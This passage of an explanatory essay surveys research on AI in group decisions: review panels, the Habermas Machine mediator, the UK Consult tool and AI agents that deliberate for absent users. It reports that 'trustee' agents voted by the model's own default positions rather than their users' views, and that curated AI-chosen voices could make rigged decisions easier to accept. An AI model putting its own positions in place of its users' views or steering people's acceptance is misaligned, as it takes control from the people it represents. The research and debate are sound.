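| All use their own judgement | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Each copies the system half the time | 24% | 97% | 75% |
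| All copy the system | 0% | 100% | 70% |

In the middle row, each member is still right 70% of the time and still judges half of the cases independently, but the panel loses nearly two-thirds of the accuracy gained by having five people. It also misses most of the system's errors. Independence can reduce accuracy when the system is better than the panel. If the system were right 90% of the time, five members who ignored it would lower accuracy to 84%.

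Reviewers can share errors without copying each other, because people who read the same misleading file tend to make the same mistake. Giving each reviewer a separate copy of one AI agent won't help much if the agent makes the same choices nearly every time, as the one in the farming cooperative study did.

People also find it hard to tell when a second opinion is really new. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* describes an MIT study from November 2026 which found that even a very capable assistant won't make people more accurate if they don't realise that it is telling them something they already know, and that this can make them less accurate. For example, suppose that half of all claimants are eligible, and that a reviewer reads a file and thinks this claimant is 70% likely to be. The system, working from the same file, also gives 70%. A reviewer who treats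 the two as independent will multiply the odds:

7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 5.4, or an 84% chance

The right answer is still about 70%, because the system has added no new evidence, but the reviewer now feels sure enough to skip the phone call that might have settled the matter.

Experiments with real groups suggest that discussion doesn't restore reviewers' independence from the AI. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked individuals and groups to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Groups followed the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. This fits the finding that people are more open to an algorithm when they decide with someone else. But groups were more confident when they overturned wrong advice, and their accuracy varied less across different kinds of defendant. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that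 replacing one reviewer with a committee will catch more errors.

The arithmetic suggests that a panel could improve its decisions with little extra effort by collecting each member's judgement before anyone sees the system's recommendation or hears the others. The funder's panel could score applications privately, then look at the system's ranking, and spend its meeting on the applications where its scores and the ranking differ most. This wouldn't catch mistakes that the panel and the system share.

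### Someone whose job is to disagree

Groups can also assign one member to argue against the favoured option. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues gave this role to a language model, which argued against either the AI's recommendation or the majority's view. They found some evidence that groups relied on the AI more appropriately when the language model challenged the recommendation. In most cases, the language model didn't make the task feel like much more work.

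This remedy is one of the few tested on groups. The result is encouraging but tentative, and older research on human dissenters gives a reason for caution. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a group member who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than one who was only playing the part. People may discount an objection if they know the speaker would have objected to anything.

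If they don't discount it, the dissenter can do harm by arguing against good advice. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and a dissenter challenges every recommendation. If the challenges overturn 60% of the wrong recommendations and just 5% of the right ones, then for every 100 cases:

errors caught − good recommendations rejected = 3 − 4.75 = −1.75

The group with a dissenter catches most of the system's errors but is still less accurate than the system. It would do better to use the dissenter only when the system is uncertain or a mistake would be hard to reverse. It also helps if the dissenter can look up new information, because arguing from the same file adds no evidence.

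### Planted errors

To tell whether any of these remedies works for its own staff, an organisation needs to know how often they catch mistakes. Ordinary records don't show this, because the errors that reviewers miss look like good decisions. Okoone recommends inserting advice that is known to be wrong and checking whether reviewers reject it. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

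An agency can estimate a reviewer's catch rate directly by planting errors, because it knows the right answers, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. If the reviewer catches 140 of 200, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. Twenty errors are too few to compare two reviewers fairly, but an agency could combine a team's results to compare two screen designs or two time limits.

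A reviewer who rejects every recommendation would catch all the bad ones, so an agency that measures the catch rate also needs to measure how often reviewers reject correct recommendations. It could, for example, have a second person thoroughly check a random sample of cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

Planting errors also changes how people behave. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of images did. If an agency plants many errors, reviewers will probably become more alert, and the agency will overestimate the share of errors they catch when none are planted. Planting errors all the time would keep reviewers more alert, but may also lead them to distrust good advice.

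The results apply only to the kinds of error that the agency planted. A reviewer who always notices a wrong date of birth may still miss a plausible misreading of a medical report, and test designers tend to choose errors that are easy to invent. Real errors uncovered on appeal make better test material. The agency also has to make sure that a planted refusal never reaches an actual claimant, and the simplest way is to use old cases with the names changed.

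Planted errors don't work for judgements of merit, because these have no correct answer. The research funder could instead borrow a method from the farming cooperative study. In a practice session with old applications, it could randomly show each panel member either a high or a low score from the system for the same project. The difference between the two groups' marks would show how much the panel follows the system.

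## AI as a mediator between people who then decide

An AI mediator drafts or summarises shared positions from opinions that participants write, and the participants then vote on the result. Supporters argue that it is acceptable for AI to do this writing because people still control the input and the outcome.

When an AI mediator drafts a statement of someone's position, that person knows better than anyone whether the draft is right. Reviewers in most of the oversight jobs that go wrong lack this advantage. A judge who checks a risk score, for example, can't know how the defendant will behave. Checking the draft also takes only a minute, while writing a paragraph that five people who disagree will all sign can take an evening. Whether the AI is more accurate than people matters less here, since a question such as whether 16-year-olds should vote has no correct answer to measure either against.

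The protection is incomplete because participants can tell whether a draft misstates their own view, but not whether it misstates other people's views or whether the system discarded a draft they would have preferred.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a mediator that they built at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. A group of about five people discusses a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

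1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the 16.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the winner becomes a draft. The system repeats this to produce several drafts.
5. The group members rank the drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
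6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The system uses the critiques to write revised drafts, and people rank those too.
8. People choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Participants never talk to one another, and they know that an algorithm writes the statements. They vote only on drafts that have already won a simulated election.

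The voting rule is the Schulze method, which is useful when a group's preferences go round in a circle. Suppose nine people rank three drafts:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Of nine people comparing drafts A, B and C, six prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. Whichever draft wins, a majority prefers another one.

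The Schulze method compares chains of victories. The strength of a chain is the number of people behind its weakest victory. B lost to A directly, but B beat C and C beat A, which makes a chain from B to A:

- **A to B:** 6
- **B to A, through C:** the smaller of 7 and 5, which is 5
- **A to C, through B:** the smaller of 6 and 7, which is 6
- **C to A:** 5

A's chain to each rival is stronger than the rival's chain back, so A wins. In this example the method in effect ignores the narrowest majority, the 5–4 vote for C over A. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all the candidates. Under another reasonable rule, with two points for each first place and one for each second, A and B would tie on 10.

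### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They gave the mediators some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

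The machine's lead over amateurs was modest. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. Neither mediator received critiques in this experiment, so it doesn't show how the machine compares with a person who can revise a statement after hearing objections.

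The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups split three to two. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

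Another 372 people rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change, so reading other people's opinions wasn't enough to produce the convergence. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from having a mediator at all. If so, the machine would be useful mainly because it is quick and cheap.

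Dissenters influenced the statements. They made up 29% of the average divided group, and their position had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. The weight measures where a statement falls between agreement and disagreement, but not whether it keeps the minority's reasons.

People may also defer to the text. In two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written. Some had probably learned from the others, but some may just have preferred a polished paragraph to one they had written in five minutes.

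Any influence a mediator has on opinion matters more when many groups use the same one. Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, discussed the same nine questions in separate groups. On five questions, opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

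The groups might have been responding to the same good arguments, or the AI might have influenced them all in the same direction. The researchers found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned to one side and how many of its members moved to that side. But the estimated link was positive (p = 0.15), so the test doesn't rule out a modest effect. The assembly also lacked the expert testimony and fact-finding that real assemblies normally include.

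### Predicted votes and real stakes

Two years later, several of the same researchers wrote about the machine again in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They describe its statements as proposals that people can criticise, approve or reject, and discuss questions the experiments did not answer.

One problem is that the simulated election uses predicted rankings. It did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed, but it is fair only if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who use non-standard English. In the nine-person example, suppose the model predicted that four people would rank A first, but two of them really preferred B to A. On their true preferences, B would beat A 5–4 and C 7–2, so B should win outright.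 The system would still choose A, and the group might never see B. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes.

They also doubt that anyone could check a statement that combines 1,000 opinions, which might be bland or include views that nobody expressed. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in groups of ten until one statement remains. People could inspect the statement at each stage. However, if each stage simply adopted the majority's position, six people at six of the ten tables in six of the ten groups would be enough to control the result:

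6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people out of 1,000

The machine tends to give minorities extra weight, which makes this extreme result less likely, but nobody has shown that it would still do so after three rounds of merging.

The machine's design also assumes that people are sincere. A participant who wants a small tax rise might demand a huge one to pull the statement in that direction. Participants in the experiments had little reason to do this because the statements had no effect on policy. People may behave quite differently when a benefit or a planning decision is at stake.

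Some critics reject the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas didn't say deliberation should be organised around reaching it. Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a statement of what the group disagrees about. That is a fair answer about what the system can produce, but the system still selects drafts by how much it predicts people will like them, so a vague draft may do better than one that states the disagreement precisely.

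Other critics care about what people lose when they never speak to each other. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should enhance the human relationships in democratic participation. An earlier system, tested in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), kept people talking to each other. It suggested ways to phrase messages in online political arguments, and users could accept, change or ignore the suggestions. When one person had the assistant, their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though their positions on policy stayed the same.

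### Several statements instead of one

A mediator can show the range of opinion instead of producing one statement for everybody. On Polis, an online platform, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Software groups people who vote alike, then shows where the groups agree and disagree. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) notes that Taiwan and Australia have used Polis in national policymaking.

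Polis shows where people disagree and keeps their own words, so a model has less room to misrepresent them. But it works mainly from votes on separate statements and makes little use of people's reasons. It also can't find a compromise that no participant has written down.

Generative social choice tries to fix this by having a language model write new statements, then selecting a small set that represents people in proportion to their numbers. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, define what this requires. If *n* people share *k* statements, each statement represents *n*/*k* people, so with 100 people and five statements each represents 20. The set is unfair if there is a group of at least *n*/*k* people, another possible statement and some rating level such that:

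- everyone in the group would rate the other statement at that level or higher, and
- everyone in the group rates the statement assigned to them below that level.

From 100 people, Fish and colleagues' method looks for a group of 20 and a statement for which the lowest rating anyone in the group would give is as high as possible. It assigns those 20 people to the statement, then repeats the search with the remaining 80.

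If 20 people would all give some statement at least 5 out of 6, at least one of them will end up with a statement they rate at 5 or more. When the method first assigns one of the 20, all of them are still available, so it could choose a statement that 20 people rate at 5 or more. It must therefore choose one at least that good, and the person it assigns must rate that statement at 5 or more.

The guarantee does not entitle a group of 19 to its own statement. Even when a larger group agrees on a statement, up to 19 of its members can end up with one they like less.

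In a pilot on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues collected the views of 100 US residents, used GPT-4o to produce five statements, and showed them to another 100 people. In this second group, 84 people said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". Abortion is a hard test, so the result is impressive, although the statements only had to represent opinions and didn't have to settle on a policy.

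The proof assumes that the model predicts people's ratings perfectly. In tests by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly predicted which of two statements a person had rated higher about 87% of the time. Boehmer and colleagues proved a version of the guarantee that weakens gradually as the predictions get worse. Their rule also gives each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the majority's opinion gets nine-tenths of the words, because a summary that gave both equal length would mislead a reader.

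A group that has to sign something, such as a contract or a resolution, needs a single text. Several statements are more useful to a minister who wants to know what the public thinks, because a single statement that everybody can accept may hide the disagreement the minister has to deal with.

### Sorting the public's answers

Governments already use AI to summarise far more opinions than the Habermas Machine has handled. The UK government's tool, Consult, reads the written answers to a public consultation and proposes themes for each question. Officials can add, edit or remove themes before the tool sorts the answers by theme.

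Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on treatments such as botox and lip fillers, which drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. The *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) gives it an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. This score combines precision (the share of the tool's labels that reviewers considered right) with recall (the share of the right labels that the tool found):

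F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, about a quarter of the tool's labels would be wrong, and it would have missed about a quarter of the correct labels. The evaluation also found that the themes ranked in nearly the same order of popularity as in the reviewers' version. That is reassuring about the main themes but not about rare ones. If 800 people mention safety and the least common theme is a religious objection from 15 people, the tool could miss all 15 without changing the order.

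The reviewers also seem to have started from the tool's answers. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a government page, reports that they left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median review time of 23 seconds. These conditions favour automation bias, so the score may overstate how often people working alone would agree with the tool. The Department for Transport used a better test for a similar tool, comparing the tool's output blind with the work of human analysts.

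Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* reports that the tool's sorting matched that of at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These figures aren't comparable, because the tool could match either group, and a tool that always copied the first group would score 100%.

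A fairer comparison is possible if agreement means giving the same answer. The groups disagreed in 45% of cases, and the tool could match only one of them in each. So at least 38 of its 83 points must come from cases where it matched both groups, and at most 55 can. Its average agreement with a single group therefore lies between:

(83 + 38) / 2 ≈ 60% and (83 + 55) / 2 = 69%

That still beats 55%, but by much less than the headline suggests.

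*AI Tool Used in UK Gov Decision to Abolish Ofwat* (Greenberg) reports that experts needed 22 hours to check the tool's results. If that is the total, they spent about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. The UK government has said that it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response, though they will always review the themes and the sorting on a dashboard. This is reasonable for counting common themes but riskier when a single response contains a decisive argument. A consultation isn't a vote, and a surgeon's report of an unknown danger may matter more than 500 repeats of a familiar complaint.

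Consult also lacks the Habermas Machine's main protection, because the people whose opinions it summarises don't vote on the summary. A government could send each respondent the themes assigned to their answer and ask whether those themes were right. This would correct some errors and measure accuracy by the judgement of the people who know best what they meant.

### Whether the losers accept the decision

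Even a fair process leaves some people with a decision they opposed. Their acceptance of that decision as legitimate is called losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could increase losers' consent by letting people hear from those who disagreed with them.

In the experiment, a politically balanced sample of 181 people in the United States voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strong priority for domestic job applicants. The researchers varied two factors, which made four groups.

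| | Explored other people's profiles | Saw only the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Had an AI interview** | 42 | 48 |
| **No interview** | 44 | 47 |

The interview was a 45-minute spoken conversation with an AI about the participant's life and views. A chart arranged the profiles by each interviewee's predicted support for the proposal. Participants had to open three profiles, one from each part of the range, and could hear recordings of people describing their experiences. Then everyone saw a decision that went against their own vote.

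The table shows the effect of the profiles on people who hadn't had an interview, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the group reached the decision | +0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the decision | +0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to abide by it | +0.34 | 0.06 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | +0.29 | 0.06 |
| Support for the policies | +0.10 | 0.32 |

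People who explored the profiles also saw others as more rational and more worthy of respect, but they weren't significantly more willing to talk to them. They reported some change in their views, but their measured positions hardly moved. The tool apparently made people more accepting of defeat without persuading them that they had been wrong, which is what one would hope for if the aim is consent.

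The effect on trust was much smaller for people who had been through the interview. The researchers' estimates imply:

0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18 standard deviations

Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. But a real process would presumably interview the people who vote, and the profiles increased trust least among those who had been interviewed.

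The comparison also favored the profiles, because people without them learned only that the majority had voted the other way, with a brief justification. Several later said they wanted vote counts and reasons. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the voices and how much a simple vote count would have achieved.

The decisions weren't real either. The researchers chose which profiles each participant saw so that the average predicted support matched the announced result. Someone who supported a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and an opponent saw the reverse. This design made sense because the researchers wanted to study how everyone reacts to losing, but it meant that the profiles raised trust in a decision nobody had made. One participant rightly wondered whether the percentages were real, then felt reassured on hearing their own recording, which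 was genuine.

An official could do the same thing deliberately, by choosing sympathetic voices from the winning side to make a rigged or harmful decision easier to accept. Governments could always pick convenient quotations, but AI makes it easy to show each citizen a different selection of voices, and someone who sees only their own chart can't detect this.

Higher trust is an improvement only if people can still tell fair decisions from unfair ones. Suppose people accept 60% of fair decisions and 40% of unfair ones, and a tool raises these figures to 80% and 60%. People now accept more decisions but are no better at spotting unfair ones. To test whether a real tool does this, researchers could show some participants an accurate crowd and others an arranged one, then compare how much trust rises in each group.

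Participants in follow-up interviews wanted evidence trails, credible oversight and ways to question the outcome. Organisations that run public deliberations have similar concerns. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) reports on workshops with 35 people from such organisations, where one of the main difficulties was explaining clearly how a process had reached its result. Publishing the full vote count and letting people open profiles at random would make an arranged crowd much easier to detect, but would not reveal that whoever chose the proposals had left out a better one.

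## AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf

An AI mediator helps only people who take part, because they still have to write their opinions and vote on the drafts. An AI representative instead states views or votes for someone who is absent. The person tells the agent what they think, and it joins discussions that the person may never hear about.

### The case for sending an agent

Most people are absent from most of the decisions that affect them. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys) gives the example of a tenant committee deciding whether to approve a rent increase. Even people who are entitled to vote often lack the time to do it well. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* notes that Californians faced ten statewide propositions in November 2024, and that the official guide was 128 pages long. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*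 (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the fund manager Vanguard offered small investors a say in how it votes their shares, only 2% of those eligible signed up.

The best argument for an agent is that it can speak for people who would otherwise not be heard. If a tenant can't come to a meeting, for example, an agent could at least tell the committee that the tenant would accept a smaller rent increase, and the tenant could correct it if that was wrong.

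An agent can also take a separate position on each issue, while a voter must choose between whole party programmes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested whether language models could predict such positions. During Brazil's 2022 election, 267 people chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Models trained on the choices of half of these people predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation. The four best models were right between 69% and 77% of the time. They usually did better than a rule that assumes people want whatever their own side's candidate proposes.

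Those models are now old, and an agent that has interviewed someone should know more than their age and education. But the predictions were less accurate for conservatives and for people without a college education, and unequal accuracy can change a result. Suppose 400 people support a proposal and 600 oppose it, and their agents vote correctly for 85% of supporters and 70% of opponents:

votes in favour = 400 × 0.85 + 600 × 0.30 = 520

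The proposal passes by 520 to 480 although most people oppose it, and the agents were right 76% of the time.

### What faithful representation means

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define an agent as a faithful representative of a person if the group reaches the outcome it would have reached had that person taken part. To measure how far an agent falls short, they compare how much participants would be expected to value the outcome with the agent and with the person, and take the largest difference across a range of decision procedures.

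Requiring an equally good outcome is less demanding than requiring the agent to copy the person, because the agent can use different words. But it is more demanding in one way, since a small mistake in an early comment can change the draft that everyone responds to next.

Jarrett and colleagues tested AI agents that stand in for people, using the AI mediator behind the Habermas Machine. They trained models to write the critique a given person would make of a draft statement, and tested them on 462 people whose answers weren't used in training. When the agents' critiques replaced the real ones, the final statements scored about as well as those based on the real critiques. However, a model estimated these scores, and no person rated the statements. The researchers say they built the agents for simulations and don't advocate using them as substitutes for human accountability.

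Critiques from untrained agents lowered the estimated scores, even when they replaced only one person's. But when a second model compared the final statements with the originals, replacing one critique made about the same difference whether or not the agent was trained. The researchers think this is because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. This is a weakness of judging agents by outcomes, because if a procedure ignores someone's input, an agent that writes nonsense for them will produce the same outcome as they would have. Testing agents with many procedures, as the definition requires, would reduce this problem, but the experiment used only one.

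An absent person might have changed their mind during the discussion, which also makes it hard to know what they would have done. An agent could try to predict what the person would conclude after more thought. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows the risk of this, using 100 invented American voters. "Delegate" agents predicted how each voter would vote, while "trustee" agents estimated which vote would serve that voter best.

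On contested issues, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own default position for 57% of voters when it acted as a delegate, and for 72% when it acted as a trustee that gave most weight to long-term interests. Across the four models in the study, switching from delegate to trustee raised average support for more immigration from 59% to 92%. Where experts largely agree, as on cutting carbon emissions, the switch moved votes towards the experts' view. A trustee may therefore help people who lack information, but on questions of value it transfers influence from the voter to the company that trained the model.

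### How Habermolt works

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where agents deliberate for their users:

1. An agent interviews the user and writes what it learns into a memory, which is a text document that the user can edit.
2. On a schedule that the user sets, the agent looks through open deliberations, joins those it rates its memory as good enough for, and writes a short opinion without consulting the user.
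3. Agents read one another's opinions and can propose statements for the whole group. Every agent ranks the statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner.
4. The user can change anything the agent wrote, including its rankings, and the site immediately recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows the user the action that an AI judge rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

Users can also have their agent interview them about a topic before it writes an opinion. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations.

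Low and colleagues tested whether the agents expressed their users' own views by measuring how similar the opinions in each deliberation were to one another, with 1 being the closest possible match. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745. Those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, but there were only 33 of them. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the agents had substantial memories of their users.

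The likely explanation is that a model gives its own usual answer when the memory doesn't settle the question. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider mix of models, were just as similar to one another (0.747). Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive either. But the users may have agreed with each other, and people who sit through an interview may hold more unusual views. A better test would have the same agent write an opinion on the same topic before and after an interview, then ask the user which was closer to their own view.

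Habermolt's instructions for agents to open with a clear claim and avoid words such as "however" may also have distorted users' views. When users corrected their agents, they often softened claims that were too strong or added a consideration the agent had left out.

### Statements that people accept and statements they can use

A group of agents has to produce something that its users would accept and that a government or committee could act on. These aims conflict. Nearly everyone can accept that AI companies should be transparent, but a rule that they must publish certain documents within 30 days of a release will lose some support.

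Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using opinions from ten deliberations. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, estimated whether each user's agent would prefer the resulting statement to one written by a single model in one attempt. The judges also scored how specific the statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The table shows the method that did best on each measure.

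| Method | Preferred, OpenAI judge | Preferred, Anthropic judge | Specificity, OpenAI judge | Specificity, Anthropic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's agents write and rank statements | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model writes a statement and is told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that agents don't recognise the specific statement as their own. That fits the OpenAI judge's scores, but the Anthropic judge rated the specific statement almost as popular as Habermolt's. The conflict between the two aims is plausible, but its size depends heavily on which AI judges the statements, and no users rated them. One suggested remedy is to have a model make the winning statement more specific. The group would then need to vote again, because people might reject the new details.

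### Agents for public input on AI policy

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested agents with both fictional and real people. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. In their main task, five agents discussed how to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic such as AI and privacy, and another AI wrote the final policy.

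In an earlier version of the experiment, agents wrote rules in ordinary prose and agreed at the earliest opportunity every time. The fictional people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own group's policies, and in 69% of policies from groups where they had no agent. A budget forces more disagreement, because money for one priority has to come from another.

In the largest experiments, the agents stood for 368 fictional Americans whom a language model had described. The researchers measured each one's influence by comparing their preferred budget with the group's:

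similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences

If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chooses 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

When all the agents ran on Google's Gemini models, the average similarity was 75.0, compared with 68.8 for groups in which the person had no agent, so sending an agent gained about 6.2 points. Each additional ten words per message gained another 0.36 points. An agent told to write 100 words would therefore gain about 3.4 points over one told to write five, which is more than half the benefit of sending an agent. Agents also had more influence if they were less cooperative, gave exact percentages or spoke later. In a separate experiment with models from five companies, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Two people with the same views could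 therefore have unequal influence because of the model they use or how they instruct it.

The researchers then recruited 746 people in the United States. Each took part in three processes: speaking for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and being interviewed by a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent and 6.1 with the single AI.

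Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from the most favourable of their three satisfaction measures. The middle columns of this table give effects in standard deviations.

| Measure | Sending an agent, compared with single AI | Speaking directly, compared with single AI | Share of gap recovered |
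|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, comparing all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Participants generally said that their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt it had been "steamrolled". These ratings measure whether people felt represented, not whether the group reached the outcome it would have reached with them present. In the direct discussion, every other member was an AI, so the experiment can't show how agents compare with people deliberating together. Participants split evenly when asked whether they would prefer agents or people deliberating together.

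The researchers present agents as a way to amplify what people say, not to replace them, and recommend exploring their use cautiously. They see particular promise in technical subjects and in decisions that depend on confidential information, which a company could share with an agent but not with the public. But people can't correct an agent if confidentiality prevents them from knowing what information it received or why it took a position.

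### Whether an unused right to correct gives control

Of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Low and Duys accept that if people never return, their agent stops representing them and instead reflects the firm that built its model. They found that getting people to return was at least as hard as representing them.

People can stay in control without intervening. Someone who sets up a monthly bank payment and never changes it still controls it, because they chose the amount and the bank pays exactly that. But an agent on Habermolt takes positions on questions its user may never have considered, so the user's silence can't count as approval of opinions they haven't seen.

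Some of the other 83 users may have read their agents' opinions and been satisfied. The site could find out by showing users a random sample of those opinions and measuring how many they would change. If they would change 3%, it matters little that few people make corrections, but if they would change 30%, about 700 of the 2,404 opinions would be wrong. The weekly emails can't provide this estimate because they are designed to show the opinions most likely to be wrong.

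A right that people seldom use can also work as a threat. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "police patrols", in which legislators inspect government agencies themselves, from "fire alarms", in which they rely on complaints from people whom an agency harms. But relying on complaints works only if someone notices the harm. When an agent misstates a tenant's view, usually only the tenant could notice, and the tenant has an agent because they aren't present.

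Users who notice a mistake may still be unable to undo it. A correction on Habermolt can update the agent's memory, which changes what it writes in future, but similar opinions in earlier deliberations stay the same until the user finds and edits each one. Users have more to check as an agent does more for them. A correction also comes too late if the decision has already been made, for example if a tenant committee has approved a rent increase.

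Pettit argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that people's control over a state, rather than the benefits it brings them, makes its power legitimate. By that standard, an agent that guesses its user's views correctly still doesn't give the user control. The right to correct the agent gives users real authority only if they check in time, and most of Habermolt's users don't. A group could reduce this problem by having agents abstain when their memory doesn't cover a question, and by reporting separately how many votes users had confirmed. A result of 520 to 480 means much less if users confirmed only 90 of those votes.

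### The comparison with elected representatives

Defenders of AI representatives can reply that few people supervise their elected representatives either. Most voters never read their representative's voting record, yet we don't usually conclude that elections give them no control.

In an election, a few attentive voters can protect everyone else. Suppose a politician would otherwise tie, and 9% of voters follow what the politician does, half of them supporters. If those supporters vote for the opponent after a scandal, the politician loses by nine points, and the inattentive 91% also get a new representative. By contrast, when 9% of users correct their AI agents, the other 91% are still left with whatever mistakes their own agents made.

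Rivals and journalists also look for politicians' mistakes. Lechterman writes in *The Perfect Politician* that politicians are in principle accountable to all their constituents equally, because they compete for their approval. No one has a similar reason to examine what one tenant's agent said. If thousands of agents share a model, they may also make the same mistake at once, which would look like public agreement.

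Elections also authorise someone to decide. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that a society's autonomy requires it to authorise certain decisions. A person who signs up for an agent has authorised it to speak for them, but that doesn't give a group of agents the right to make decisions that bind anyone else.

One advantage of agents over politicians is that they are easier to correct. A voter who agrees with a politician about schools but not housing has to wait for the next election and then accept or reject both positions together, while a user can correct an agent on housing the same day. Agents may therefore serve attentive people better than politicians do, but they may also serve people who don't pay attention worse.

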